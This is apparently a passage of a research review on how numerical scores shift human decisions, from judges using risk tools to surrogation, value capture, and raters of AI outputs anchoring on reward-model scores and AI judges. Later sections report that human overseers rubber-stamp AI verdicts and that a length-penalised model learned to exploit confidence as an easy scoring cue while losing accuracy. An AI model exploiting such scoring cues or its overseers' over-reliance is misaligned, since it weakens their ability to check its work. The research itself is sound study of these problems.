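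The conflict between a score and a value it leaves out was sharper in Virginia's courts. Young people reoffend more often than older people, so risk tools give them higher scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because young offenders seem less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied what happened after July 2002, when the state introduced a risk score for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences. If someone scored below a cutoff, a ticked box on the front of their sentencing papers recommended an alternative to jail or prison.

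People weren't randomly assigned, so the researchers compared those whose scores fell just above and just below the cutoff. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to be jailed or imprisoned, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The two groups had almost the same risk, so the box seems to have caused the difference. It might still have worked by changing judges' beliefs about risk. The score itself was on a later page, and judges who didn't turn to it may have thought that people with a ticked box were much safer than people without one.

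Stevenson and Doleac also compared defendants before and after the change. Relative to older defendants, young defendants became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences became 12% longer. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increases would have been 15 percentage points and 53%. In the version published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac conclude that judges' systematic departures from the recommendations suggest they were pursuing other objectives.

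This is evidence against full attribute substitution, in which a judge would answer "how high is the score?" instead of "what sentence is right?" The judges evidently kept considering youth, although it had no number in its favour. That doesn't mean they gave it as much weight as before. Some of the 4-point rise could have come from judges learning that young people reoffend more than they had thought, and some from judges becoming less willing to accept youth as an excuse. (Prosecutors negotiate many sentences, so these were not purely judges' choices.)

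Overall, the tool moved punishment from people with low scores to people with high ones without changing how many went to jail or prison. Courts also appeared to use the scores less over time. An effect that is clear in a half-hour experiment may therefore fade over several years of use, at least if people decide the score isn't helping them.

### One risk assessment, two kinds of defendant

In *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2019) asked 340 American judges with experience of criminal sentencing to sentence a defendant in a fictional case. The experiment's four versions varied whether the defendant was relatively poor or relatively affluent and whether the judge received a risk assessment.

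Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* reports that judges given the assessment were less likely to incarcerate the affluent defendant but sentenced the poor defendant more severely. An average over all the defendants would have hidden much of this difference, as it did in Dane County.

If the assessment had only led judges to give risk more weight, it should have pushed both defendants' sentences in the same direction, unless judges already thought the poor defendant was riskier. Or it may have changed how they saw poverty. Without an assessment, a judge may treat poverty as a partial excuse for a crime. With one, the same judge may be thinking about whether the defendant will reoffend, and may treat poverty as a sign that they will. The judge could be changing their beliefs about risk, giving the excuse less weight, or both, and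 the sentences alone can't show which. The assessment still affected real judges, despite their experience.

### A new recommendation about an old score

The closest evidence of what professionals do when their beliefs stay the same comes from Kentucky. In the spring of 2011, court officers there already sorted defendants into low, moderate and high risk, and could tell the judge the level during a short phone call about bail. That June, a new law recommended that judges release low- or moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. The law didn't change how officers calculated risk, and it made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

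In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) analysed about 131,000 cases from before and after the law. The rate of release without money bail for people at low or moderate risk started at 31% and rose by 15 percentage points relative to the rate for people at high risk. Judges still required money in about half of the cases where the law advised against it.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some may have been hearing it for the first time. Albright estimates that judges had already used it in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the remaining cases, she finds that the recommendation increased release without money bail by 30% to 40% among people near the cutoff between moderate and high risk. She also looked at people with only minor charges and no risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low risk,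 so the official level should have added almost no information, but their rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright explains the change with a model of what judges stand to lose. A judge who releases someone without money bail faces criticism if that person then commits a crime or misses court. A judge who requires money never faces that criticism, but bears some cost if the person can't pay and stays in jail. In the model, the judge requires money if

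chance of detention × cost of detention < chance of misconduct × cost of a visible mistake

Suppose that half the people who are asked for money stay in jail, and that the judge gives each detention a weight of 1 and each visible mistake a weight of 4. The judge then requires money whenever the chance of misconduct is above 12.5% (0.5 / 4). If the recommendation lets the judge share the blame with the legislature, a visible mistake might have a weight of only 2. The threshold then rises to 25%, and a defendant with a 20% chance of misconduct goes home without paying, although the judge's estimate of the risk has not changed.

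The evidence fits this account but doesn't prove it. Judges may have come to think that the defendant's freedom mattered more because the legislature had said so, which would be a real change in the weight they gave that value. Or they may have wanted to avoid giving a reason for overriding the recommendation, though a few words on the phone were enough. Either way, the risk category had been available all along, and decisions changed because of advice about how to use it. That advice also favoured the defendant's freedom, which had no score, over the risk that the officers had measured.

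### When professionals set a score aside

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which of about 15,000 calls a year to investigate for abuse or neglect. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes an algorithm that estimates the probability that an investigation would end with the child being placed outside the home. The workers can't investigate every call, and trying to would burden many families for no reason, but missing a child in danger can be fatal.

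De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that workers changed their behaviour after the county introduced the tool. But they were less likely to follow it when the displayed score was a wrong estimate of the risk, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. This is evidence about beliefs. Workers who accepted every score would have followed the wrong ones as often as the right ones, so they must have used something else they knew about the family.

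Lee and colleagues review another study of the same hotline, by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), which compared the workers' decisions with those the algorithm would have made alone. The gap between the rates of referral for investigation for Black and white children was 20% under the algorithm and 9% under the workers. This shows that workers did not defer to the score, but not whether the score changed the weight they gave to different values, because that would require knowing what they would have decided without it.

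Other professionals may be worse at catching mistakes. Lee and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova (2024), in which people monitoring an automated system were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large American criminal courts about when they use a score and when they ignore one. He also watched hearings in one of the courts. The hearings usually lasted about five minutes, and judges often first saw the papers when the case was called. Several relied on the score most when they had no time to read the rest of the file, even if they doubted the score's accuracy. One judge found scores useful only when they were very high or very low.

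The judges set scores aside when they thought a case was more or less serious than its score indicated. One described a 62-year-old who was charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine and had a high score because of a long criminal record. The judge said the score should not decide the case. Esthappan later watched the same judge detain a man despite his low score because he had been carrying a gun with an extended magazine, which the tool did not take into account.

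Judges also used scores to defend their decisions. One admitted citing the score when a victim wanted the defendant locked up and the judge did not. In court, judges would mention a score that supported their ruling, and say they were ruling "despite" the score when it didn't. The reasons judges give in court could make scores look more influential than they are, because a judge may decide first and cite the score afterwards.

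These interviews are better evidence of how judges justify decisions than of how much weight they give to different values. Green and Chen's participants did not report caring more about risk after seeing a score, whether or not their weights had changed, and judges may be no better at noticing a change in their own weights. A judge who can explain why a score was wrong about one defendant may not know how scores affected their earlier decisions.

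### Why effects at work may look smaller

Professionals usually have more information than the short profiles in Green and Chen's experiment provided. The officials in Dane County read a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard about the defendant's job, family and time in the area. At Georgia State University, about two thirds of the help advisers offered to students was plausibly based on information from outside the algorithm, according to a study by Schechtman and colleagues (2025) that Lee and colleagues describe.

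When people have more information, the same change in weight will alter fewer decisions. The rise in the overseer's safety weight changed her choice because B was only one point ahead. If she were also weighing cost, speed and a dozen other things, many pairs of models would be more than one point apart, and her choice between those pairs would stay the same. Scores could therefore have a substantial effect on weights but only a small effect on decisions in the field.

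Lee and colleagues suggest that experience and a culture that expects people to use their own judgment may help them discount a score, but their study did not vary either one. Experience alone can't be enough, since the 340 judges had plenty of it. The way an organisation presents the score may matter more. Officers at the university knew that the score was a rough signal and that no decision rested on it alone, whereas judges in Dane County, Virginia and Kentucky received advice about what to do.

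Some professionals resist scores altogether. Esthappan describes earlier research in a southern American court where judges saw risk scores as a way to supervise them and take skill out of their work, and effectively ignored them. Researchers studying a court like that would find that scores had no effect on decisions, but they would learn little about how scores affect people who take them seriously.

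### Blame for visible mistakes

Fear of blame could make professionals respond to scores more strongly than laypeople do. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that judges and lenders can be caught in a mistake only after a lenient decision. Such fear can't have influenced Green and Chen's participants much.

Esthappan's judges described this imbalance. Several dreaded a news story about someone they had released, and in one county they had a name for the wish to stay out of the local paper. They described no similar pressure over people they had detained needlessly. Albright cites Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), who found that judges became harsher after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime, even though the arrest gave them no information about the person in front of them.

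A score can make this pressure worse because it leaves a record that critics can use later. Albright cites Milwaukee's district attorney, who faced calls for removal after a person given low bail later killed someone. Critics complained partly that the bail had not matched the risk assessment. McLaughlin and Spiess model this kind of penalty.

A low score can have the opposite effect by giving a lenient judge some protection. Virginia used a separate tool for people convicted of sex offences, which could only lengthen the sentences that the state's guidelines allowed. Yet Stevenson and Doleac found that incarceration and sentence lengths for this group fell overall after the tool was introduced. They suggest that a low score protected judges politically when they gave a lenient sentence. It is hard to see how the tool could have lowered sentences by teaching judges that sex offenders were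 less dangerous than they had believed, because it only ranked offenders against each other and gave no probability of a new offence.

Researchers could vary who else sees the score to test whether officials follow it partly out of fear of blame. In Dane County, the lawyers on both sides had the printout, so the official always knew that someone could compare the decision with the score. In a future experiment, some officials could receive the score in confidence. If they followed it less closely when nobody else would see it, fear of blame would be part of the reason they follow it in open court. If they followed it just as closely, the explanation would more likely be what they believed about the defendant or how much they cared about risk.

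## Do people who work with a score for a long time come to treat it as the goal?

The experiments on numerical display took minutes, but an overseer may look at the same dashboard every working day for a year. She might learn the score's faults and rely on it less, or she might gradually come to think of safety as just the number on the screen. Accounting researchers call the second possibility surrogation, which means treating a measure as if it were the goal it was meant to represent.

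For example, a company that wants satisfied customers might survey them and send its managers the average score. A manager who surrogates treats that score as customer satisfaction itself, and is pleased when rewording a question raises it, even though customers are no happier.

Surrogation, or treating a measure as the value itself, differs from caring more about the scored value. Suppose the overseer learns that the safety test's questions were in model A's training data. A still leads by 2 points on the test, but her best estimate of its real lead in safety is now zero. Even with a safety weight of 1.6, her sum is 1.6 × 0 − 3 = −3, so she picks B. If she treats the test as safety itself, the sum is 1.6 × 2 − 3 = 0.2, and she picks A despite what she learned.

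### Experiments on surrogation

Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, coined the term "surrogation" and ran two experiments on how pay affects managers' decisions. People surrogated more when their pay depended on a single measure of a company's strategy than when it depended on several. The sign of surrogation is choosing an option that raises the measure when another would serve the strategy better. People paid on the measure have a financial reason to choose that way, but the tendency persisted when the researchers removed the incentive, and even when they changed it so that maximising the measure meant giving up money.

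Choi and colleagues had predicted the difference between one measure and several from the theory of attribute substitution, reasoning that people substitute the measure for the more abstract strategy. When a strategy has several measures, people are less likely to mistake any one of them for the whole strategy. Three different safety tests might likewise keep an overseer from treating one test score as safety itself, but they wouldn't help the overseer give weight to honesty, which would still have no score.

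Later work suggests that people don't need a pay incentive to start treating a measure as the goal. *Surrogation Fundamentals* (Black, Meservy, Tayler and Williams, 2021) found that managers could start doing so simply because someone gave them a measure. This happened even when they knew the measure counted no more toward their pay than other measures did. This matters for overseers because many of them may have no bonus that depends on a dashboard.

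Pay may still make surrogation worse. *Decreasing Operational Distortion and Surrogation through Narrative Reporting* (Bentley, 2019) proposes that people who earn more for raising a measure first distort their decisions to favor it, then come to believe that it does more for the real outcome than they had thought, possibly because this belief makes sense of what they have already done. The effect was larger among people with a strong preference for consistency. An overseer who has approved twenty models based on one test might similarly be reluctant to conclude that the test is poor. This would be an effect on what people believe, so evidence of surrogation does not automatically show that their values have changed.

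It also seems to matter who chose the goal. In a follow-up study, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013) found that managers who helped to select a strategy surrogated less. Taking part in the deliberations without making the choice did not have this effect. Many overseers use dashboards that other people designed, and had no part in choosing the goals those dashboards serve.

Black, Kirwan and colleagues recorded people's brain activity as they thought about measures and about strategic objectives. The difference in activity between the two resembled the difference between reading concrete and abstract words. Greater brain activity and longer response times were associated with less surrogation, which the researchers take as support for the idea that thinking harder can reduce it. However, people who are less inclined to surrogate may also take longer to answer.

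Some executives want their staff to surrogate, meaning to treat the measures on their dashboards as the strategy. Reinking, Arnold and Sutton studied 27 executives and middle managers and concluded that executives deliberately design dashboards to encourage this. Surrogation may work well for a manager with a narrow job and a good measure. It works less well for an overseer whose job includes noticing when the measure has gone wrong.

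### When people simply follow the reward

People can also work to raise a measure while knowing that it isn't the goal. In the standard economic model, workers who are paid for something easy to count, such as the quantity they produce, put less effort into things that earn them nothing, such as quality. The evidence for this prediction is mixed, but where it holds, the workers' values need not have changed.

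*The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (Akinyele, 2019) illustrates how hard it is to separate this from surrogation. Akinyele asked 80 people on Mechanical Turk to imagine running a city's water treatment plant and choose one of nine new treatments. Each treatment saved money and kept the water within the acceptable range, but could lower its quality. Participants had read that poorer water might seriously affect very young, old or ill residents. Half received a fixed sum worth $5, and the others received a bonus of 20% of the plant's savings, converted from a made-up currency.

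Akinyele scored choices on a scale from 1 to 9 and treated higher choices as more surrogation. The average was 4.56 with fixed pay and 6.98 with the bonus. He concludes that people with the bonus lost sight of the plant's wider purpose. But the bonus was still on offer when they chose, so they could have picked the treatment that paid more without forgetting what clean water is for. Lower costs were also a separate aim of the plant, not a measure of how clean the water was.

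Akinyele also had some people read that the city council wanted the largest savings regardless of the consultant's warnings, and others read that it would take warnings into account. The averages were 6.03 and 5.58, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The American bank Wells Fargo is the best-known case outside the laboratory. In *Don't Let Metrics Undermine Your Business*, Harris and Tayler (2019) argue that its managers let a measure of cross-selling (selling more products to existing customers) replace the strategy of building long-term relationships. The result was a huge scandal over fraudulent accounts. Surrogation, or treating a measure as the goal, plausibly describes an executive who saw cross-selling rise and concluded that relationships were improving. It is a less plausible description of an employee who opened a fake account to meet a sales target, since the employee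 presumably knew that this did nothing for the customer relationship.

### Value capture

In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a broader change in what people care about. A person or group begins with values that are rich, subtle or still forming. In their surroundings, often an institution, they encounter a simplified version of one of those values, usually a number. They then let that version dominate their decisions in that part of life, without adapting it.

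His opening example is a relative's holiday in Europe with two friends who wore Fitbits, which count steps. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and cancelled dinners when they were short of their daily target. They had no device that counted art or friendship, and in terms of the weighted rule, steps had gained weight relative to everything else on the holiday. Steps may also have come to stand for health, which includes much that a step counter can't measure.

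#### Law schools and governments

Nguyen's main evidence comes from research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder on the *US News* ranking of American law schools. Before the ranking existed, applicants often read about each school's mission, visited, and thought about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Afterwards, most seemed to assume they should get into the "best" school, meaning the highest-ranked one.

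A school that put its effort into serving a poor local community would fall in the ranking, and then lose donations and applicants. Most schools eventually reorganised around the things the ranking counted, such as students' grades and test scores. Nguyen accepts that administrators may have done this without changing their values, because they had little choice. He considers the applicants a clear case of value capture, since a majority appeared to care about rank itself, and not only because employers did.

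The evidence about applicants is limited. Espeland and Sauder studied online discussions, and people who discuss law schools online may be unusually interested in rankings. The applicants before and after the ranking were different people, so the comparison can't show that anyone's values changed. Nguyen's definition doesn't require such a change, because it includes people who adopt a ready-made value before working out their own, as well as people who give up a value they already had.

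He also describes the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, the committee behind it published a long report warning that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and tried to improve their rank, although no money or other concrete reward depended on it. But prestige is still a kind of reward, and a fall in the ranking gives a government's opponents something to complain about.

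#### Using a number without being captured by it

A person can aim at a number every day without being captured by it. Nguyen's example is someone who buys a step counter to feel healthier and, after a few months, asks whether it is working. If they feel no better, they change the target or stop using the device. They still judge the number by their fuller idea of health. Similarly, an applicant isn't captured if they want a well-ranked school because it will help them reform immigration law, but would accept a lower rank for better training in activism.

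Nguyen uses the term "application capture" for cases where people still describe their values as they always did, but use a metric to decide whether they have lived up to them. An academic may sincerely say she cares about truth and understanding, but judge all her papers by their citations. An overseer could likewise say she wants models to be safe and honest, but count any release with a high safety score as a success. Asking her what she values would not reveal the change.

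Nguyen thinks metrics are tempting partly because they are easy to understand, and people tend to trust what they understand easily. Metrics also offer some of the pleasure of a game, in which players know exactly what they are trying to do and how well they are doing it. And they make it easy to justify a decision to someone else, which may appeal strongly to an overseer who has to explain each release to a committee.

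#### Why the loss might matter

Nguyen's case applies even when people choose to adopt a metric, as they often do. He argues that values serve people better when they fit the people who hold them. Following the philosopher Elijah Millgram, he thinks people achieve that fit by living with a goal for a while and adjusting it if they are bored or miserable. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to advance up the standard scale of difficulty and dreaded his climbing days. He was happy once he began to look for elegant climbs and to move with as much control as he could.

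A large institution's metric doesn't allow that kind of adjustment. English landholders once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support a family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, and only local people could say how big it was. An acre is the same size everywhere, which suits an official in a distant capital, but he learns less from it about what the land is worth to a family. Nguyen doubts that better metrics would solve the problem, because an institution needs its numbers to mean the same thing everywhere, which makes them a poor fit for any particular person.

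The argument applies only in part to someone judging AI models. Her job is to decide well for other people, not to find goals that improve her own life, and some of her personal priorities may not belong in the decision. But she may know things the score's designers did not. If model A will be used in a hospital, its bluffing matters more than it would in a video game, and a fixed formula might not reflect that.

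#### What shared numbers are good for

Nguyen agrees that people can't do much together without shared targets, such as those for cutting carbon emissions or raising vaccination rates. He once helped his university's humanities departments agree to ask its administration for 5% more faculty posts and a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour. He would also have liked to ask for more creative work, but nobody could have tracked it over the years. He recommends "value federalism", in which people share some values across a whole society and leave others to small groups or individuals, much as a federal country does with its laws.

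Numbers also help outsiders hold powerful organisations to account. If a company says that it used careful judgment before releasing a model, nobody outside can check. If it publishes the share of dangerous requests that the model refused, a regulator can compare the figure with last year's or with a competitor's. The regulator can do this without knowing the testers or the model well because the figure requires little background knowledge, which is also why Nguyen is wary of it.

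This is a good argument for publishing scores, but not for adopting them as goals. The overseer could report the refusal rate to the regulator and still consider other things when making decisions. That may be hard to keep up, because once outsiders judge the company by the number, its staff have a reason to raise it whether or not they think it deserves the attention.

### How to tell what has changed

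Suppose a company has shown an overseer safety scores for a year and paid her a bonus when the models she approved scored well. She now approves models like A, which she would once have rejected. She may be doing this for the bonus. She may give safety more weight when she sees a score, as in quantification fixation, and go back to her old weights when she doesn't. Or her values may have changed permanently.

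The company could find out by ending the bonus and later taking away the scores, while giving her the same safety facts in words.

| What explains her new choices | Bonus ended, scores still on view | Bonus ended, scores gone |
|---|---|---|
| She was following the reward | She returns to B | She returns to B |
| Scores raise the weight of safety while she can see them | She still picks A | She returns to B |
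| Her values have changed | She still picks A | She still picks A |

The last row could also come from habit, or from something she learned about safety during the year. To check, the company would need to ask what she believes about each model and repeat the test some months later with unfamiliar models. It would also need a comparison group of overseers who had never seen the scores, in case everyone at the company had become more concerned about safety. Her choices would have to be confidential, since the prospect of being blamed for approving a low-scoring model gives her a reason to follow the score, much as a bonus would.

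If she still picks A after all this, she may have come to care more about safety itself or only about what the test measures. The leaked test can distinguish the two. If she cares more about safety, she should stop relying on the score when she learns that A has seen the questions, whereas if she has surrogated, she will keep choosing the higher score even though she can explain what is wrong with it.

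### People who use AI scores for years

No long-running study appears to have followed people who use AI scores and tested whether their values changed. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that conversations with language models temporarily shift people's priorities toward personal concerns. This is evidence that contact with AI can affect values, but the paper did not study scores.

*Culture in the Code* (2026) extends Nguyen's idea to AI systems, arguing that they optimise measurable stand-ins for human values and leave less room for the values themselves. The argument concerns what developers build into AI systems and provides no evidence about the people who oversee them. A system trained from the start to maximise a reward score also differs from the step-counter users and law students in Nguyen's examples, because it may never have had a richer value to lose.

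Data from several years of sentencing in Virginia give some reason to doubt that people who work with a score inevitably come to treat it as the goal. Judges appeared to follow the risk tool less closely over time, when they should have followed it more closely if they had come to see a low risk score as the purpose of sentencing. But the score was only one page among many in a defendant's papers, and the judges had a long professional tradition of thinking about punishment in other terms. Someone who oversees AI models may have no such tradition and no other information alongside the score, especially if she learned the job from the dashboard.

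## What happens when people who rate AI outputs see a model's score?

When a judge in Virginia followed or ignored a risk score, the decision affected one defendant. People who rate AI outputs can also affect later scores, because developers use their ratings to train reward models. If seeing a score leads raters to give less weight to accuracy and more to tone, the next reward model may score outputs the same way.

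### Where raters see scores

A rater comparing two answers may see an AI system's verdict in the labelling tool or ask a chatbot for help. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a project that combined human and AI labels. The project's guideline for human annotators covered the use of language models and web search.

People also confirm or correct ratings proposed by AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' outputs. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, argues that experts who see the proposed rating before forming their own opinion tend to approve it. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) calls this the "rubber-stamp effect". Later, a developer who has trained several versions of a model may compare their average reward scores and keep the version with the highest.

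Suppose the overseer has to choose between two answers to a medical question. A reward model gives the first answer 7.1 and the second 6.8. For simplicity, suppose each score is the average of the answer's ratings for accuracy and tone.

| | Accuracy | Tone | Reward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 6 | 8.2 | 7.1 |
| Second answer | 7 | 6.6 | 6.8 |

The first answer is less accurate but more pleasant, and the overseer sees only the totals. If she gives accuracy more than about 62% of the weight, she should prefer the second answer. At 70%, the second answer gets 6.88 and the first gets 6.66. The first answer's reward score is 0.3 higher, but under the Bradley–Terry model that lead gives it only a 57% chance of being preferred.

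An average score over thousands of answers can hide the same trade-off. If one version of a model tends to write answers like the first and another like the second, a developer who keeps the version with the higher average has chosen tone over accuracy, perhaps without knowing it. The developer has adopted the reward model's weighting of tone and accuracy, much as patients may have adopted an expert's weighting when they chose drug plans.

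### Raters who saw an AI system's verdict

Recent experiments have mostly tested whether AI help makes raters more accurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked paid raters to check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker had already examined the sentences, and the researchers varied how much of its work raters could see. They focused on 280 sentences for which the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower. The fact-checker judged 60.5% of these sentences correctly, and raters working alone judged 69.3% correctly.

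Raters who saw an AI fact-checker's search results and quotations from its sources were right 73.3% of the time. Raters who saw its verdict and a confidence percentage were not reliably more accurate than unaided raters, and they did worse on the sentences the fact-checker had got wrong. They relied on it too much even though the percentages were low. Showing the verdict alone had no reliable effect on those sentences, but that isn't enough to show that the percentage caused the over-reliance. In a later round, when raters had more practice, showing them the fact-checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence together reduced their accuracy.

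Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found a similar pattern across 3,957 items, which included possible deception and unsafe plans. Without help, groups of three raters correctly judged 36.7% of the items that one AI model got wrong. When raters saw three possible answers from that model, with reasons, their accuracy on these items fell to 20.6%. With a different model, which split each task into steps and filled in many of the answers, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Raters did better on the items that the models got right, so their overall accuracy changed by only a percentage point or two. Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so the help may not have caused all of the difference. The first method showed raters no confidence scores, which suggests that people can over-rely on a model without seeing a number.

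One of their results could reflect a change in weights. When raters had help with detailed plans for AI agents, they recognised fewer of the unsafe plans (81.2% or 84.9%, depending on the method, compared with 89.7% without help) and more of the safe ones. This could happen if raters became less worried about missing a danger, but also if they believed an AI system that was too quick to call plans safe, and accuracy figures alone can't distinguish these explanations.

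Checking an answer may not protect raters from over-reliance. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies. In the second, people read answers from a version of GPT-4 that they knew was usually right, then researched the questions online. They became more confident in its answers even when the answers were wrong. In the first study, which had 192 participants, reading the model's arguments for both possible answers helped people when the model was wrong but did not improve their overall accuracy. These studies measured over-reliance and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

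The clearest evidence of anchoring comes from a task with no single correct answer. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people marked the themes in quotations from community conversations. A majority of annotators agreed with 40% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without seeing them, and with 81% to 87% when they saw them first, depending on how the labels were displayed. The number of quotations marked with the theme "basing decisions on data" rose from 4 to 19.

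Annotators who saw labels from another model, Llama 3.1, moved toward those labels about as much as others had moved toward GPT-4's, although the two models agreed with each other only moderately. This suggests that people's labels depended partly on which model's labels they saw, and that the shift toward GPT-4 was not just people accepting themes they had missed. The annotators were deciding which themes were present, not which mattered more, so this was not a change in the weight they gave to each theme.

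People's attitudes to AI may also affect how carefully they check its output. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators corrected tables of emissions data that an AI system had filled in, and those with a more favourable view of AI left more of the system's errors uncorrected. The study did not assign these attitudes at random, so they may not be the cause of this over-reliance.

### A score in a delivery game

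In the experiment closest to a weight effect, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*) taught people the rules of a simple video game in which a vehicle crosses a grid to reach a destination. A player loses 1 point for most moves, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching the destination. People then watched pairs of short journeys, usually three moves each, and chose which showed better behaviour.

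A journey can have a good score so far but leave the vehicle in a bad position. Suppose the vehicle picks up a coin on one journey and scores −2, and picks up nothing on another and scores −3. If collecting the coin leaves it six moves farther from the destination, the second journey is better overall.

One group of about 40 people saw each journey's score so far. A second group of similar size saw its "opportunity cost", meaning how much the journey had reduced the best final score still possible. A third group saw no numbers. The researchers didn't tell anyone to use the numbers, but people's choices shifted toward agreeing with whichever number they saw. The vehicle's final position influenced choices less in the group that saw the score so far than in the group that saw no numbers.

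We would expect this if seeing a number led people to give one consideration more weight than another. People could work out most of the score so far by counting moves and coins, though seeing it may have corrected their arithmetic. Seeing the opportunity cost probably changed their beliefs more, because the best route was hard to find. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that people weren't simply learning the rules better, since seeing each number made their choices fit that number's measure best.

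Still, people may have taken the number as a hint about what the researchers wanted. The number also came from the game's rules, not from a reward model that could be wrong. And the score and the position mattered only as ways to earn points, whereas someone weighing an answer's accuracy against its tone may have firmer views about what each is worth.

### Expectations about a model

A score can also influence raters before they see any output. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each use one of six language models for three tasks, such as writing a message to an employer. Before starting, each person saw a page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. Some saw the page for a stronger model than the one they would use, and others for a weaker one.

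People who had seen a stronger model's page rated the intelligence of the model they were about to use at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 among those who had seen a weaker model's page. The gap narrowed after the three tasks but did not close. Which page people saw made no reliable difference to the quality of their finished work, which depended on the model they actually used.

Changes in people's impressions were related to whether the model had met their expectations, with standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50 on two measures. The coefficients for the quality of the work were −0.01 and 0.11, and neither was reliable. But GPT-5 graded that work, and its grades correlated at only about 0.3 with human raters' grades, so noise in its grades could have hidden a real link between quality and impressions.

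This effect comes from people's expectations of the model, not from a change in the weight they give to different values. It shows that ratings depend on what people have heard about a model as well as on what it produces. The same could be true of the thumbs-up ratings from users that OpenAI has used in training.

### Length and confident tone

Raters can see at a glance whether an answer is long or sounds confident, but checking its facts may take an hour. Evaluability therefore predicts that length and tone will have too much influence on preference labels. Two early studies, both from 2024, supported this. Singhal and colleagues found that preference labels were correlated with length, and Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found that raters noticed fewer factual errors in assertive answers. The second result is a belief effect, because raters thought the assertive answers were more accurate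 than they were. A preference for length is harder to classify, since a longer answer may contain more useful information.

More recent work suggests such labels are still in use. For *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), four people re-judged pairs of answers from a well-known preference dataset published by Anthropic. Their judgments suggest that labels favouring length or flattery are not uncommon in it, although two of the four also co-wrote the paper.

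Reward models can also rely on superficial features more than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that such features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the choices of trained preference models but −0.12 with human choices, and traced the difference to patterns in the training data. AI judges vary more in how much they rely on such features. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), when people called two answers equal and an AI judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time, but two of the smaller models favoured length slightly less than people did.

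Developers have tried to remove the preference for length, with mixed results. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that an older reward model favoured wordy answers to school mathematics problems, while newer ones sometimes penalised them. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model with a penalty for length. Its answers became shorter, but confidence partly replaced length as an easy cue for high scores. The model expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended questions.

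### From labels to the next reward model

A score could influence its own successor in several steps, and the evidence is much better for some of them than for others.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Raters who see a machine's label or score change their own labels | Yes, with themes in quotations and in the delivery game |
| They do so because their weights have changed | Suggestive, in the delivery game only |
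| The changed labels alter the next reward model | Yes, in the delivery game and with deliberately swapped labels |
| The reward model passes the change on to the AI system it trains | Yes for changes that developers make to a reward, but not for a change that began with a displayed score |
| Scores from the new reward model shift the next raters further | An argument by Dietz, without an experiment |

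*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how firmly raters hold their preferences. Fifty people chose between pairs of AI answers and explained each choice, but on some trials the explanation page presented the rejected answer as their choice. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps. A score might easily influence raters who hold their preferences this loosely, but Wu did not show them any scores.

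Wu then reversed some of the labels and trained reward models on the data. Reversing 10% of the labels reduced the models' accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily miss. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs that were the closest calls did far more damage than reversing them on the clearest 30%. A modest change in weights would also mostly affect close calls, such as the choice between 7.1 and 6.8, though it probably wouldn't reverse all of them.

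Average reward may not reveal the problem either. Wu reversed half the labels, which left them with no useful information, and trained a reward model on them. As this model selected from more answers, its scores for the selected answers kept rising, but scores from a better reward model showed no real improvement. The first model's scores also correlated more strongly with answer length (0.39) than those of a model trained on the original labels (0.16).

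Comparing a model with human raters can be misleading if the raters have seen its output. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 0.47 on a standard accuracy measure against labels from people working alone, and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The second score was higher because people had moved toward GPT-4's suggestions, not because GPT-4 had improved. Replacing human raters with AI judges may not solve this, since *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that showing AI judges earlier scores also makes their ratings less independent.

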